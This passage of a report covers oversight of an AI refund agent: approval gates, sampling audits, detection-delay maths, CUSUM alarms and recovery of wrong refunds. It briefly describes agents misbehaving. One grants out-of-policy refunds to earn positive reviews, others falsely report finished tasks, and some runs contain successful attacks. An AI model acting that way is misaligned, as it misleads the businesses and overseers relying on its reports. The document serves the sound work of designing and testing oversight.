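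If a shop corrects its rule on restocking fees but leaves hundreds of wrong refunds on file as approved precedents, the agent could repeat the mistake. The shop should mark those refunds as errors or remove them from the records the agent consults. It can then run the corrected agent on past requests, with payments disabled, to check that the fault is gone and no new one has appeared.

### An experiment with government buyers in Punjab

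The best field evidence on loosening advance approval comes from government purchasing in Pakistan. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes a study with the government of Punjab and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy goods such as pens, printer paper and light bulbs for public offices. Normally an officer orders the goods, takes delivery and sends the paperwork to a separate monitoring office, the Accountant General's. The monitors approve the payment or ask for more documents, and they can delay it for months.

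The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first carried on as before. The second received more authority. Each officer in it could spend 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash without prior approval, and an official checklist limited the documents that monitors could demand for other purchases. The third could earn bonuses for getting good value, and the fourth received both the authority and the bonuses. Auditors could still examine the cash purchases after the end of the financial year, so the experiment reduced advance approval but kept the later audit.

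The researchers compared prices across about 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods. Officers with more authority paid about 9% less than the unchanged group for equivalent items. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could have been chance. The officers with more authority didn't buy worse goods, and very high prices didn't become more common, as they might have if officers had used their freedom to steal.

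Extra authority saved around 15% where monitors were slow to approve purchases, but made almost no difference to prices where they approved promptly, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the study. The researchers measured slowness by the share of purchases that a district's monitors left until June, the last month of the financial year. They hadn't planned this comparison and couldn't assign monitors to districts at random, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

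Suppliers probably charged more when they expected to wait for their money, but that can't fully explain the saving. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that delays alone could account for it only if suppliers had charged 242% annual interest. Officers with more authority also reported spending 16% more time on procurement.

Much of this doesn't carry over to refunds. The officers used their freedom to find better deals, but an AI agent won't work harder if nobody checks its refunds in advance. Some of the monitors may have delayed payments to extract bribes, which a shop's refund reviewers have little opportunity to do. The officers also knew that breaking the rules could damage their careers. An agent has no career, so audits improve its work only if somebody uses the findings to correct it. The study measured prices for standard goods, not how many payments were wrong or how many customers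 lied.

As in Punjab, the value of approving refunds in advance depends on who does the approving. Slow monitors there cost the government more than their checks saved. Even where monitors were prompt, loosening their control didn't noticeably raise prices. A shop could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning small refunds to prior approval or immediate payment, then auditing both groups the same way.

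## The case for combining the two

A company doesn't have to use one method for every refund. It could hold a $900 refund for approval, let the agent send a $12 refund at once, and change both rules as it learns how often the agent is wrong. Supporters of this approach think the check should depend on the action and on the agent's record.

More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to recommendations along these lines after a meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026. Under the recommendations, companies would match human oversight to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and would relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable. Each company would decide where to set the limits.

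### Approving what can't be undone

The simplest combination is to require approval for irreversible actions and audit the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes for this purpose, each with a default rule.

| Class | What happens after a mistake | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | Act without asking |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
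| R2 | A further action can make up for the mistake at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

The researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, putting 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and only 18 in R2. The protocol has its own labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but none corresponds to R2, so a shop that relied on them couldn't mark a concession as something it can put right for a small cost.

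Unspent store credit that the shop can cancel probably belongs in R2. A card refund is closer to R3, because the shop usually needs the customer's help to get the money back. But if the shop asked a person about every R3 action, it would again be approving nearly every card refund, including those for $5. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility can't replace a judgment of how serious the harm would be, so the shop also has to consider the amount. If 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds exceeded $100, approving only those would take two and a half hours a day instead of 50 hours.

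Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action involved. Their gate would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have paused for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

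All 11 of the gate's extra catches came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 and had no advantage. The gate also didn't reduce the number of approvals. The replay gave R2 actions no budget, so it didn't test the feature that would help a shop most. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

People may also disagree about what is reversible. When one of the researchers re-rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the original class, and most of the others were higher. A shop should test its assumptions, for example by trying to cancel a store credit that a customer has partly spent.

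### Accepting the refund now and paying later

In another design, the shop accepts the refund at once but delays the payment so that an auditor can still stop it. The agent tells the customer that the shop will send the $40 in three days. The payment then goes out automatically unless an auditor has blocked it. The shop has to delay its instruction to the processor, since Stripe allows only 30 minutes to cancel a card refund.

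Pre-approval holds a refund until somebody looks at it, while delayed settlement holds it for a fixed time. If there are too few auditors under delayed settlement, fewer refunds get checked, but no queue builds up. By the third day, the auditor may also have the warehouse's report.

US banks already use provisional payments when customers report errors in electronic transfers. According to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*, the institution generally has 10 business days to investigate, but can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the customer full use of the money in the meantime. The institution makes the credit final if it finds an error and may take the money back if it doesn't, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations under Regulations E and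 Z*. A bank can do this because it holds the customer's account, but a shop can't debit a customer's card account in the same way, so it has to keep the money until the audit period ends.

Some blockchain systems divide payments into two stages. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes "optimistic rollups", which process transactions away from the main blockchain and presume they are correct unless somebody proves otherwise. Users can move money within the system quickly but typically wait days to withdraw it, so that others have time to challenge a false transaction. A shop could similarly give the customer store credit at once and let them exchange it for a card refund after three days. The shop would still have to pay on time any customer who is legally entitled to money.

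A waiting period is useful only if somebody checks during it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes that claims for damage caused by agents become payable unless somebody disputes them within a set period. Both the claimant and the challenger put down a deposit. According to the paper, this depends on a challenger having a reason to act. For example, somebody who spends $3 checking a claim and stakes $40 to win $40 profits only if more than about 54% of their challenges succeed. Nobody would check refunds at random on those terms when 2% are wrong, so the shop has to pay auditors to do it.

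For one-off errors, the delay saves very little. At a 5% sampling rate, the shop's auditors identify 0.8 wrong refunds a day on average, and blocking each one saves $20 more than trying to recover it later. The shop therefore gains $16 a day by making 1,000 customers wait three days.

Systematic faults are a better reason to delay payment. If a misread rule produces 100 wrong refunds a day, up to 300 are still unpaid when an auditor finds the fault, and the shop can stop them all. The shop could get much of this benefit while making fewer customers wait if it delayed only the kinds of refund that have gone wrong before or that a recent rule change affects.

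The agent also must not treat a pending refund as final. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests agents on payments whose outcome is still uncertain, where an action that would be correct later can be costly if taken now. For example, if the agent sends a replacement on the assumption that an auditor will block the lamp refund, and the refund then goes through, the customer gets both.

### Relaxing approval as the agent proves reliable

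*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for giving an agent more freedom one skill at a time. At first, a person reviews all the agent's drafts. The agent then proposes actions for approval, and eventually acts alone under monitoring. A shop could treat full refunds on unopened returns as one skill and compensation for damaged goods as another.

The rules depend on the *correction rate*, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. For the agent to move up a level, its correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has a reliable quality score, the agent must pass that too. A person must then authorise the change. The agent moves down automatically if its correction rate rises too far or it meets requests that are too unfamiliar.

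It makes sense for an agent to lose freedom more easily than it gains it, because a mistaken demotion only adds some checking. But if promotion requires the correction rate to fall, an agent that never needed a correction couldn't be promoted, because its rate would already be zero. A shop would do better to require a low rate over enough cases. Weber and Taneja's small pilot, which used an AI judge to score written answers, didn't test the promotion rules.

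Other developers have made similar proposals. *Soei* (2026) describes five levels for agents that write software. People approve or review the work at the lower levels and audit samples at the fourth, and an agent automatically returns to a lower level if, for example, a model upgrade worsens its results. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, still requires approval for every workflow its agent submits. Before relaxing this requirement, its developers want evidence that the agent can handle a type of action without human correction.

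A company should also demand fewer errors from an agent that acts alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants became widely used despite their mistakes because a person could catch those mistakes before they took effect. Refunds paid without prior review lack that protection, so an agent that was good enough to propose refunds may not be good enough to issue them on its own.

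*CARE* has some of the best evidence on how an agent's record changes in live use. Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by Meituan, trained its own customer-service model to replace GPT-5.4. The first version handled more simulated cases successfully than the untrained model it was based on, but inspectors found more failures in its conversations. Over five rounds of training, the failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, while GPT-5.4's rate was 4.60%. These figures cover all kinds of failures, not just wrong refunds. Each new version had to pass a simulation, an inspection and a comparison with live customers, and then a person had to approve its release.

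According to the study, behaviour that was correct under one policy can be wrong under the next. If a shop shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30, thousands of correct refunds under the old rule don't show that the agent will apply the new one. The shop should therefore go back to closer checking after a change to the model or the returns policy.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced the same choice between checking everything and checking a sample long before AI agents existed. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for moving between the two. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works on a production line. Applied to refunds, the steps are:

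1. Check every refund until *i* in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of refunds, chosen at random.
3. As soon as a checked refund is wrong, return to step 1.

The shop doesn't need to know the agent's error rate beforehand, because the amount of checking adjusts to it. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas. Let *e* be the share of refunds that are wrong. The average number of refunds in a period of full checking is:

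u = (1 − (1 − *e*)^*i*) / (*e*(1 − *e*)^*i*)

The average number that pass through during a period of sampling is:

v = 1 / (*f* × *e*)

The shop checks all of the first group and a fraction *f* of the second. The long-run share of refunds checked is therefore:

F = (u + *f*v) / (u + v) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)^*i*)

Suppose the shop requires 100 correct refunds in a row and then checks 5%. If 2% of refunds are wrong, full checking lasts for 327 refunds on average. Another 1,000 then go through during sampling, of which the shop checks 50. In total, it checks 377 of 1,327 refunds, or 28.4%. The table gives results for other error rates, assuming reviewers recognise every wrong refund they see.

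| Refunds that are wrong | Refunds checked | Wrong refunds nobody checks, per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.0% | 4.6 |
| 2% | 28.4% | 14.3 |
| 5% | 89.9% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

Fewer wrong refunds escape at a 10% error rate than at 2%, because at 10% the agent almost never gets 100 right in a row. The shop would then take about a year, on average, to reach the sampling stage. The most wrong refunds escape at an error rate of about 2.5%, when 15 per 1,000 refunds are wrong and go uncaught. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*, and a company can set it by choosing *i* and *f*.

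These are long-run averages. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of different lengths and found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of about 2,000 items or more, which is two days of refunds at the shop.

A hundred correct refunds in a row are fairly weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time still has a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, the shop would need about 600 correct refunds in a row. Dodge's plan can use a shorter run because sampling continues afterwards, and full checking resumes if an error turns up.

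### Gentler versions

The plan is hard to staff because the workload changes suddenly. The shop needs 50 hours of checking a day at one stage and 5 at the other, and a single wrong refund switches it back to the 50-hour stage. Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point and reviews several later versions.

In a version that Dodge and Mary Torrey published in 1951, the first error found during sampling doesn't trigger full checking, but a second does if it comes within a set number of further checks, usually *i*. With the same settings and a 2% error rate, the shop would check 17.5% of refunds instead of 28.4%. This version reacts more slowly when the agent suddenly gets worse, so a third version also checks the next four items after the first error.

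When a reviewer finds an error in one refund, the next four refunds may be unrelated to it. If the agent ignored a restocking fee, for example, the reviewer should check four more refunds on items with that fee.

Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon proposed a plan with several sampling levels in 1955. A shop using it might start by checking every refund, then drop to 25% and later to about 6%, moving to each lower level after 100 correct checks. An error would send it back one level. A stricter version returns to full checking after any error, which protects better against systematic faults but brings back the staffing problem.

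Either plan can run separately for each skill, as Weber and Taneja suggest for their levels. Rare concessions would then take much longer to qualify. If the agent waives only ten fees a day, it needs at least ten days to reach 100 correct waivers.

### Where the plan breaks down

Dodge assumed that inspectors recognise every defective item, but the shop's reviewers catch only 80% of the wrong refunds they see, so they reach 100 apparently correct refunds too soon. At a 2% error rate, the shop would check 20.9% of refunds, compared with 28.4% if reviewers caught every error, and would let through 16.7 wrong refunds in every 1,000 refunds instead of 14.3. At a 10% error rate, it would check almost everything and still miss about 20 per 1,000, well above the supposed limit of 15.

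Careless reviewers would make the agent look more accurate than it is. If 2% of refunds were wrong and reviewers caught only one in five of those, the shop would check 7.3% of refunds, less than it would with careful reviewers and a 0.5% error rate. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem in their own rules and recommend testing reviewers from time to time with planted cases. But planted cases won't help with false claims that reviewers can't detect from the file. A hundred false damage claims with convincing photographs would count as 100 correct refunds and reduce the share of refunds checked.

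The plan also assumes inspectors learn the result at once. If auditors take two days to reach a sampled refund, the shop sends 2,000 more refunds at the lower level of checking before it can react. The shop could instead hold the sampled 5% for approval before payment. It would then react sooner and save the full value of each error it catches, but reviewers would have to decide without the evidence that arrives later.

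The limit of 15 wrong refunds per 1,000 depends on another assumption, that the process is in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance of error that is independent from one item to the next. One-off errors may come close to this, but a systematic fault doesn't, because it appears suddenly and affects many refunds at once. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though a different one. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

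worst-case share of errors = (1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*)

With the shop's settings this is 19/120, or about 16%, more than ten times the original limit. It would happen if every refund were correct during full checking and wrong during sampling. After 100 correct refunds, an average of 19 wrong ones would go unchecked before the shop caught one. Hryniewicz reports that a later paper compared this pattern to an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector, and that critics consider the conditions hardly realistic.

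Some customers try to outsmart the shop when they claim refunds. If the shop holds every refund during full checking and pays at once during sampling, customers can work out which stage it is in from how quickly they are paid. Somebody could request a small, honest refund, see it approved within seconds and then send in a batch of false claims. Also, if refunds under $20 never need approval and nobody audits them, customers who discover this can make false claims for $19.

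The shop can make its checks harder to predict by auditing a random sample of refunds below every limit. It should choose each one independently, because a customer could learn to avoid a check that fell on every twentieth request. It could also make all customers wait the same short time, whether or not a person is reviewing their case, but honest customers would then lose some of the speed that sampling was meant to provide.

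## How long wrong refunds go unnoticed

A fault that keeps producing wrong refunds will usually show up in the audit sample eventually, even if the sample is small. The *detection delay* is the time from the fault's first wrong refund until the fault is discovered. The shop can estimate it from the sampling rate, the catch rate, the number of wrong refunds the fault produces each day and the time auditors take to reach a case.

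### Calculating the delay

Auditors discover a wrong refund only if it is in the sample and they recognise it as wrong. The chance of both is *pd*, where *p* is the sampling rate and *d* is the catch rate. At the invented shop, this is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one in 25.

Let N be the average number of wrong refunds up to and including the first one the auditors catch. There is always at least one. With probability 1 − *pd* the auditors miss it, and the wait starts again from the beginning. Therefore:

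N = 1 + (1 − *pd*)N, which gives N = 1/(*pd*)

If the fault produces *k* wrong refunds a day, this takes 1/(*pdk*) days. The auditors also need some time, *L*, to get to a refund after the agent has paid it. The averages are then:

detection delay = 1/(*pdk*) + *L*

wrong refunds paid by then = 1/(*pd*) + *kL*

Suppose the agent misreads a rule and pays an extra 20 wrong refunds a day. On average, the first one that auditors catch is the 25th, which the agent pays after 1.25 days. If the auditors take two days to review it, the agent pays another 40 in the meantime, bringing the total to 65 wrong refunds worth $2,600.

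If the auditors need three cases to tell a systematic fault from a one-off error, the third catch comes after 75 wrong refunds on average. The two-day lag brings the total to 115 refunds, or $4,600, over nearly six days.

An unlucky shop will wait longer. The chance that auditors catch none of *n* wrong refunds is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. They have a 50% chance of catching at least one of the first 17 wrong refunds and a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 74. For a 95% chance of catching at least three, 156 wrong refunds must occur, which takes almost eight days, not counting the lag.

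The formula also assumes that auditors have the same chance of recognising every wrong refund. But a catch rate of 80% could mean that they always recognise four kinds of fault and never recognise a fifth that is equally common. They would then catch each of the first four kinds after 20 wrong refunds on average, but would never catch the fifth, however many refunds they audited.

### Frequent faults, rare faults and one-off errors

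The table shows how the delay depends on how often the fault occurs. The delay runs until the fault is first caught and includes the two-day lag.

| Wrong refunds from the fault | Average detection delay | Wrong refunds paid by then | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a day | 2.1 days | 425 | $17,000 |
| 20 a day | 3.25 days | 65 | $2,600 |
| 1 a day | 27 days | 27 | $1,080 |
| 1 a week | 25 weeks | 25 | $1,000 |

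A rare fault can run for weeks or months, but at $40 a refund it costs little more than $1,000 before an auditor catches a case. With a frequent fault, most of the loss builds up after a wrong refund has been sampled, while it waits for an auditor to review it. If the fault produces 200 wrong refunds a day and the wait is two days, the loss is $17,000. Doubling the sampling rate reduces that only to $16,500, while shortening the wait to half a day reduces it to $5,000.

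A rare fault is more serious when each case is expensive. If the agent wrongly grants a $900 refund once a week, the losses average more than $22,000 before an audit first catches the error, which is a good reason to audit large refunds more often.

Auditors have only one chance to find each one-off error. At the shop's rates, they never find 96% of these errors, or about 19 of the 20 that occur each day. To find even half, the shop would have to audit 62.5% of its refunds.

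### When the audits find nothing

Suppose the auditors check 300 refunds at random and find none where the agent ignored a restocking fee. The sample could still have missed the fault. If the fault affected a share *q* of all refunds, the chance of seeing no case in 300 would be (1 − *q*)^300, which is about 5% when *q* is 1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 1% of its refunds.

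After *n* checks with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

At 50 audits a day, 300 checks take six days, and the result is still consistent with up to 10 wrong refunds a day. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the wrong refunds they see, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Even if they recognised every one, lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean audits, or 60 days, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

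### Finding faults sooner

Auditing sooner shortens the delay without adding to the number of audits the shop does. To still use evidence that arrives later, auditors could check the agent's steps on the day of payment and reopen the case if the warehouse's report contradicts the customer.

Real delays can be much longer than a few days. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the failures. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures.

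None of these failures was a wrong refund, and one person operated the system. Wu included only failures that automated checks had missed and somebody had eventually found, so the figures don't measure how often those checks work or how long undiscovered failures last. But in Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times longer than repairing it.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's existing audit rules could not have fully prevented any of them, mostly because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. For 13 of them, rules added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind. Similarly, a shop that automatically checks every refund for an ignored restocking fee will catch that fault if it recurs, but it still needs people to read cases for faults nobody has thought of.

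A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an automated observer that inspects the assistant's output every morning at 06:30, so anything it catches is at most 24 hours old. However, no suitable failure was found during the live test, so the 24-hour figure is based only on the schedule, and the test didn't show that the observer finds failures.

Goel (2026), in *Human Oversight for AI Customer Service That Works*, recommends reviewing everything for 48 hours after a change to the agent's model, its instructions or the returns policy. Goel, who runs a company that sells customer-service agents (Robylon AI), calls this the most productive part of the sample but gives no data.

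At the shop, auditing every refund for 48 hours means 2,000 audits, which take 200 hours and cost $6,000. That is more than the $4,600 the shop would pay out on the example fault before recognising it. If the change affects only the 50 refunds a day on items with a restocking fee, auditing all of those for two days costs $300. A new model could affect any refund, so the shop might audit 25% of all refunds for two days, which would cost $1,500. The auditors would then make their third catch after an average of 15 wrong refunds instead of 75.

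Software can help auditors choose which refunds to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false successes", in which an agent signals that it has completed a task but hasn't. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a small classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as a language model acting as judge, for the same amount of human review. It took about a thousandth of a second per case on an ordinary processor, so a shop could run something similar on every refund. The classifier wasn't precise enough to replace human reviewers, and an agent that confidently pays a wrong refund may not leave the same signs as one that falsely reports finishing a task.

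Goel also suggests measuring the delay directly by introducing a fault into a test copy of the system and counting how many responses go out before sampling finds it. The shop's formula predicts an average of 25 wrong refunds. The shop should repeat the test several times, because a single run could easily end after 5 wrong refunds or after 60. If the average is closer to 100, the auditors are sampling or recognising far fewer wrong refunds than managers believe.

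### Alarms on refund totals

An alarm on the number or value of refunds can reveal a fault even if auditors can't recognise the individual cases. The simplest alarm goes off when one day's total is unusually high. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses over several days:

today's score = yesterday's score + today's refunds − expected refunds − allowance

If the result is negative, the score goes back to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a set threshold.

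Suppose the shop normally grants 50 refunds a day for damaged lamps, with a standard deviation (a measure of daily variation) of about 7. It sets the allowance at 4 and the threshold at 35. Customers then discover that the agent accepts damage claims without photographs, and the number rises to 70 a day. Each day now adds 70 − 50 − 4 = 16 to the score. The score reaches 16, then 32, then 48, so the alarm goes off on the third day. A one-day alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at 71, could miss all three days.

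The same 20 extra refunds are much harder to detect in the shop's overall total. If that total normally averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 40, a chart with an allowance of 20 and a threshold of 200 takes about 38 days on average to go off. The audit finds its first case much sooner. Separate charts for each product and refund reason are therefore more useful, but they produce more false alarms. One chart like the lamp chart might give a false alarm every few years, while 100 of them would give one every week or two.

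Refund totals also rise for reasons other than agent error, such as a holiday sale or a bad batch of lamps. Charting refunds per 100 orders removes some of this variation. The shop shouldn't update its expected figure automatically from recent totals, because a slowly growing fault would then be built into that figure. Some faults barely affect the totals. For example, an agent that overpays some customers and underpays others could leave the day's total unchanged.

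### Faults that approvers miss

Under pre-approval, a reviewer sees every refund, so the first rejection comes after 1.25 wrong refunds on average. But reviewers can reject refunds without discovering the fault behind them. If seven reviewers share the queue, each sees about three of the day's 20 faulty refunds among more than 140 cases. Each may reject two or three without realising that colleagues are doing the same. Until somebody compares the rejections, the shop still pays $160 a day for the four faulty refunds that reviewers miss.

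The UK's state pension shows how long errors can last when nobody compares cases. Financial Reporter's *134,000 people underpaid £1bn in state pensions, NAO investigation reveals* reports that the government underpaid 134,000 people by about £1 billion, with errors dating back to 1985. Caseworkers often failed to set or act on reminders to review a pension, for example when a spouse reached pension age.

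The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* found that the Department for Work and Pensions had no way to check whether individual complaints or errors shared a cause. Its quality checks focused on changes to case details, such as a new address. The department also concentrated on the largest causes of fraud and error, so it missed earlier chances to find the underpayments.

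These were underpayments by people, not excess refunds by an AI agent, but a shop's reviewers could miss a pattern in the same way. To prevent this, the shop can have reviewers record a reason for each rejection and count the reasons across the team every day. Sixteen rejections for "restocking fee ignored" would then stand out on the first day.

Counting rejections won't help if the reviewers share the agent's mistake. Suppose the returns policy says that opened items "may" carry a restocking fee, and both the agent and the reviewers think this means the fee is optional. The reviewers will approve all 20 wrong refunds a day, and the approval log will contain no rejections. Auditors trained on the same policy would miss the mistake too. The person who wrote the policy should therefore decide a few sampled cases independently, especially after the wording changes.

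### Refund errors with known dates and losses

Published accounts of AI agents granting wrong refunds give few details. Future Humanism, a website about AI, describes a case that IBM identified. A customer persuaded an AI customer-service agent to approve a refund outside company policy, then left a positive review. The agent began granting more such refunds to win good reviews. The account doesn't name the company or give dates or losses, so readers can't tell how long the fault lasted. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a CNBC article mentioning a similar case, says small AI errors can grow over "weeks or months".

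Tax refunds are much better documented. Denmark withholds tax from dividends, and foreign shareholders could claim refunds from the tax agency, SKAT. The *Report on the Danish Central Tax and Customs Administration's management of refunds* (2016), by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, found that these refunds rose from 0.68 billion kroner in 2010 to 9.3 billion in about the first seven months of 2015. The monthly average in 2015 was about 23 times that of 2010.

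SKAT didn't give the problem its full attention until outsiders warned it of fraud. At the time, it was training new staff to handle the growing number of claims. By the time of the audit report, it had reported suspected fraud of 9.1 billion kroner. A later official figure was about 12.7 billion for 2012 to mid-2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *Denmark Raising More From Dividend Tax After Fraud Reforms* (2025). Denmark had recovered 3.6 billion by December 2024, according to Hansen's *Denmark Says $500M Recovered In Dividend Tax Fraud Suits* (2024).

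SKAT could have checked these claims before paying them, but it failed to check basic facts, such as whether the claimant owned the shares and whether anyone had withheld the tax. The catch rate in the delay formula was close to zero for these false claims, so sending more of them through the same process would have found almost nothing.

The totals, by contrast, were available. SKAT sent the tax ministry monthly accounts, and in one month of 2015 refunds were 200% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Rigsrevisionen concluded that even simple analyses of the trend would have revealed a problem. A cumulative-sum chart would have been enough, provided someone was required to investigate its alarms.

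In Australia, false claims for goods and services tax (GST) refunds spread from late 2021 as people promoted the scheme on TikTok and other social media, according to Accounting Times' *ATO defends strong GST fraud controls against ANAO criticism*. The tax office set up an investigation after it saw a jump in tip-offs and in new business and GST registrations (SBS, 2024).

Accounting Times' *Audit office damns ATO safeguards in wake of $2bn GST fraud* reports that the investigation identified A$2 billion in liabilities from April 2022 to June 2023. The tax office stopped another A$2.7 billion in suspect refunds before payment and pursued more than 57,000 perpetrators, according to the same article. The rise in registrations was a useful warning because people registered businesses to claim refunds. A shop could similarly set an alarm on the number of refund requests for new accounts' first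 orders.

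## How much of a wrong refund can be recovered

The invented shop recovers half the value of the wrong refunds it finds, but that figure is an assumption. A real company's recovery rate depends largely on whether it can reverse a refund without the customer's cooperation.

### Undoing each kind of concession

| Concession | How the company can take it back | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Card refund | Cancel it almost at once, or charge the customer again | The customer can dispute the new charge |
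| Refund by bank transfer | Cancel it before the customer supplies bank details, or ask for repayment | The company usually can't debit the account |
| Unspent store credit | Cancel it in the shop's own system | The customer may have been promised it |
| Spent store credit | Stop the new order before it ships, or bill the customer | The customer may already have the goods |
| Discount, before delivery | Correct the price or cancel the order | The customer may have a binding contract at the lower price |
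| Discount, after delivery | Ask the customer for the difference | The customer has the goods and little reason to pay |
| Replacement goods | Stop the parcel, or ask for the item back | Postage and lost resale value |
| Fee waiver | Add the fee to the next bill | The customer may have closed the account |

Store credit is the easiest to take back, as long as the customer hasn't spent it. Suppose a fault causes the same number of wrong credits every day, and customers spend a tenth of their remaining credit daily. If the shop finds the fault after six days, it can still cancel about three-quarters of the wrong credit. After 27 days, it can cancel only about a third.

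A shop that gets back a wrongly sent replacement recovers only part of what it spent. If a $40 lamp costs the shop $18 to buy and $7 to post, sending one by mistake costs it $25. If the customer then returns the lamp unopened and the shop pays another $7 for postage, the shop recovers $18 minus $7, which is $11, or 44% of the $25.

Whether a business can recover a wrongly waived fee depends largely on whether it bills the customer regularly. A phone company can add the fee to next month's bill, but a shop that sold someone a single lamp has no later bill to add it to.

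### Cancelling a card refund or charging the card again

Stripe lets companies cancel some card refunds "for a short period of time". Its documentation also mentions 30 minutes, but in a paragraph about test environments, where no real money moves, so a shop shouldn't count on having that long. Stripe's support page *Canceling a refund* calls the window "very short" and gives no number.

A shop can cancel a card refund only by hand in Stripe's dashboard, so software that spots a double refund can't cancel it. Stripe also can't cancel a refund that it has processed as a reversal of the original charge, as it does with some refunds made soon after the purchase. If the payment method requires Stripe to ask the customer for bank details, the shop can cancel the refund until the customer replies, and its software can do so automatically.

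Companies can't cancel refunds made through the processor Checkout.com. According to its page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, Checkout.com may be able to reverse a refund after it clears if the company asks and supplies the payment's identifier, date and amount. The page gives no success rate for these requests.

The shop's auditors take two days to reach a refund, so they will nearly always be too late to cancel it. Both processors then suggest charging the customer again. Checkout.com recommends charging the same card and telling the customer beforehand. Stripe also suggests sending a payment link, which lets the customer decide whether to pay. Charging a saved card generally requires the customer's consent, so a company that wants this option should include it in its terms and mention it when the agent grants the refund.

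A customer who objects to the new charge can dispute it with their bank. The bank then takes the money back from the shop unless the shop can justify the charge, which is called a *chargeback*. Cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a Visa payment, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes. The shop therefore has to wait about four months before it can be sure of keeping the recovered money.

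The merchant also has to prove its case. Elavon, another payment processor, warns in its guide to Visa disputes that verbal agreements don't count as evidence. If a customer agrees by phone to repay $40, the shop should get the agreement in writing before charging the card. If the shop realises during a dispute that the customer was right, it should accept the dispute instead of sending another refund.

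Fighting a $40 dispute is rarely worthwhile. For Mastercard disputes, Elavon lists 45 days for its rebuttal, 45 days for the bank to contest it, 30 days for a further response and 10 days for the bank to request arbitration. Chargeflow puts the fee for a Visa arbitration ruling at $600.

Large companies have another reason to be cautious about recharging customers. According to Chargeflow, since April 2026 Visa has flagged merchants in most regions whose ratio of fraud reports and disputes reaches 1.5%, if they have at least 1,500 such reports and disputes a month. A company that recharged 20,000 customers in one month would exceed that minimum if 8% of them disputed the charge.

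Even when a customer willingly repays, the shop doesn't recover its full loss. Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original sale after a refund, and normally charges another fee if the customer repays through a new charge. Staff time matters more. If each attempt takes 10 minutes, it costs the shop $5, so at a 50% recovery rate the shop loses money on average by pursuing anything under $10. Many overpayments are smaller than that. For example, if the agent ignores a $6 restocking fee on a $40 lamp, the shop can ask for only $6 back, because the customer was entitled to the other $34.

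### When the customer can keep the money

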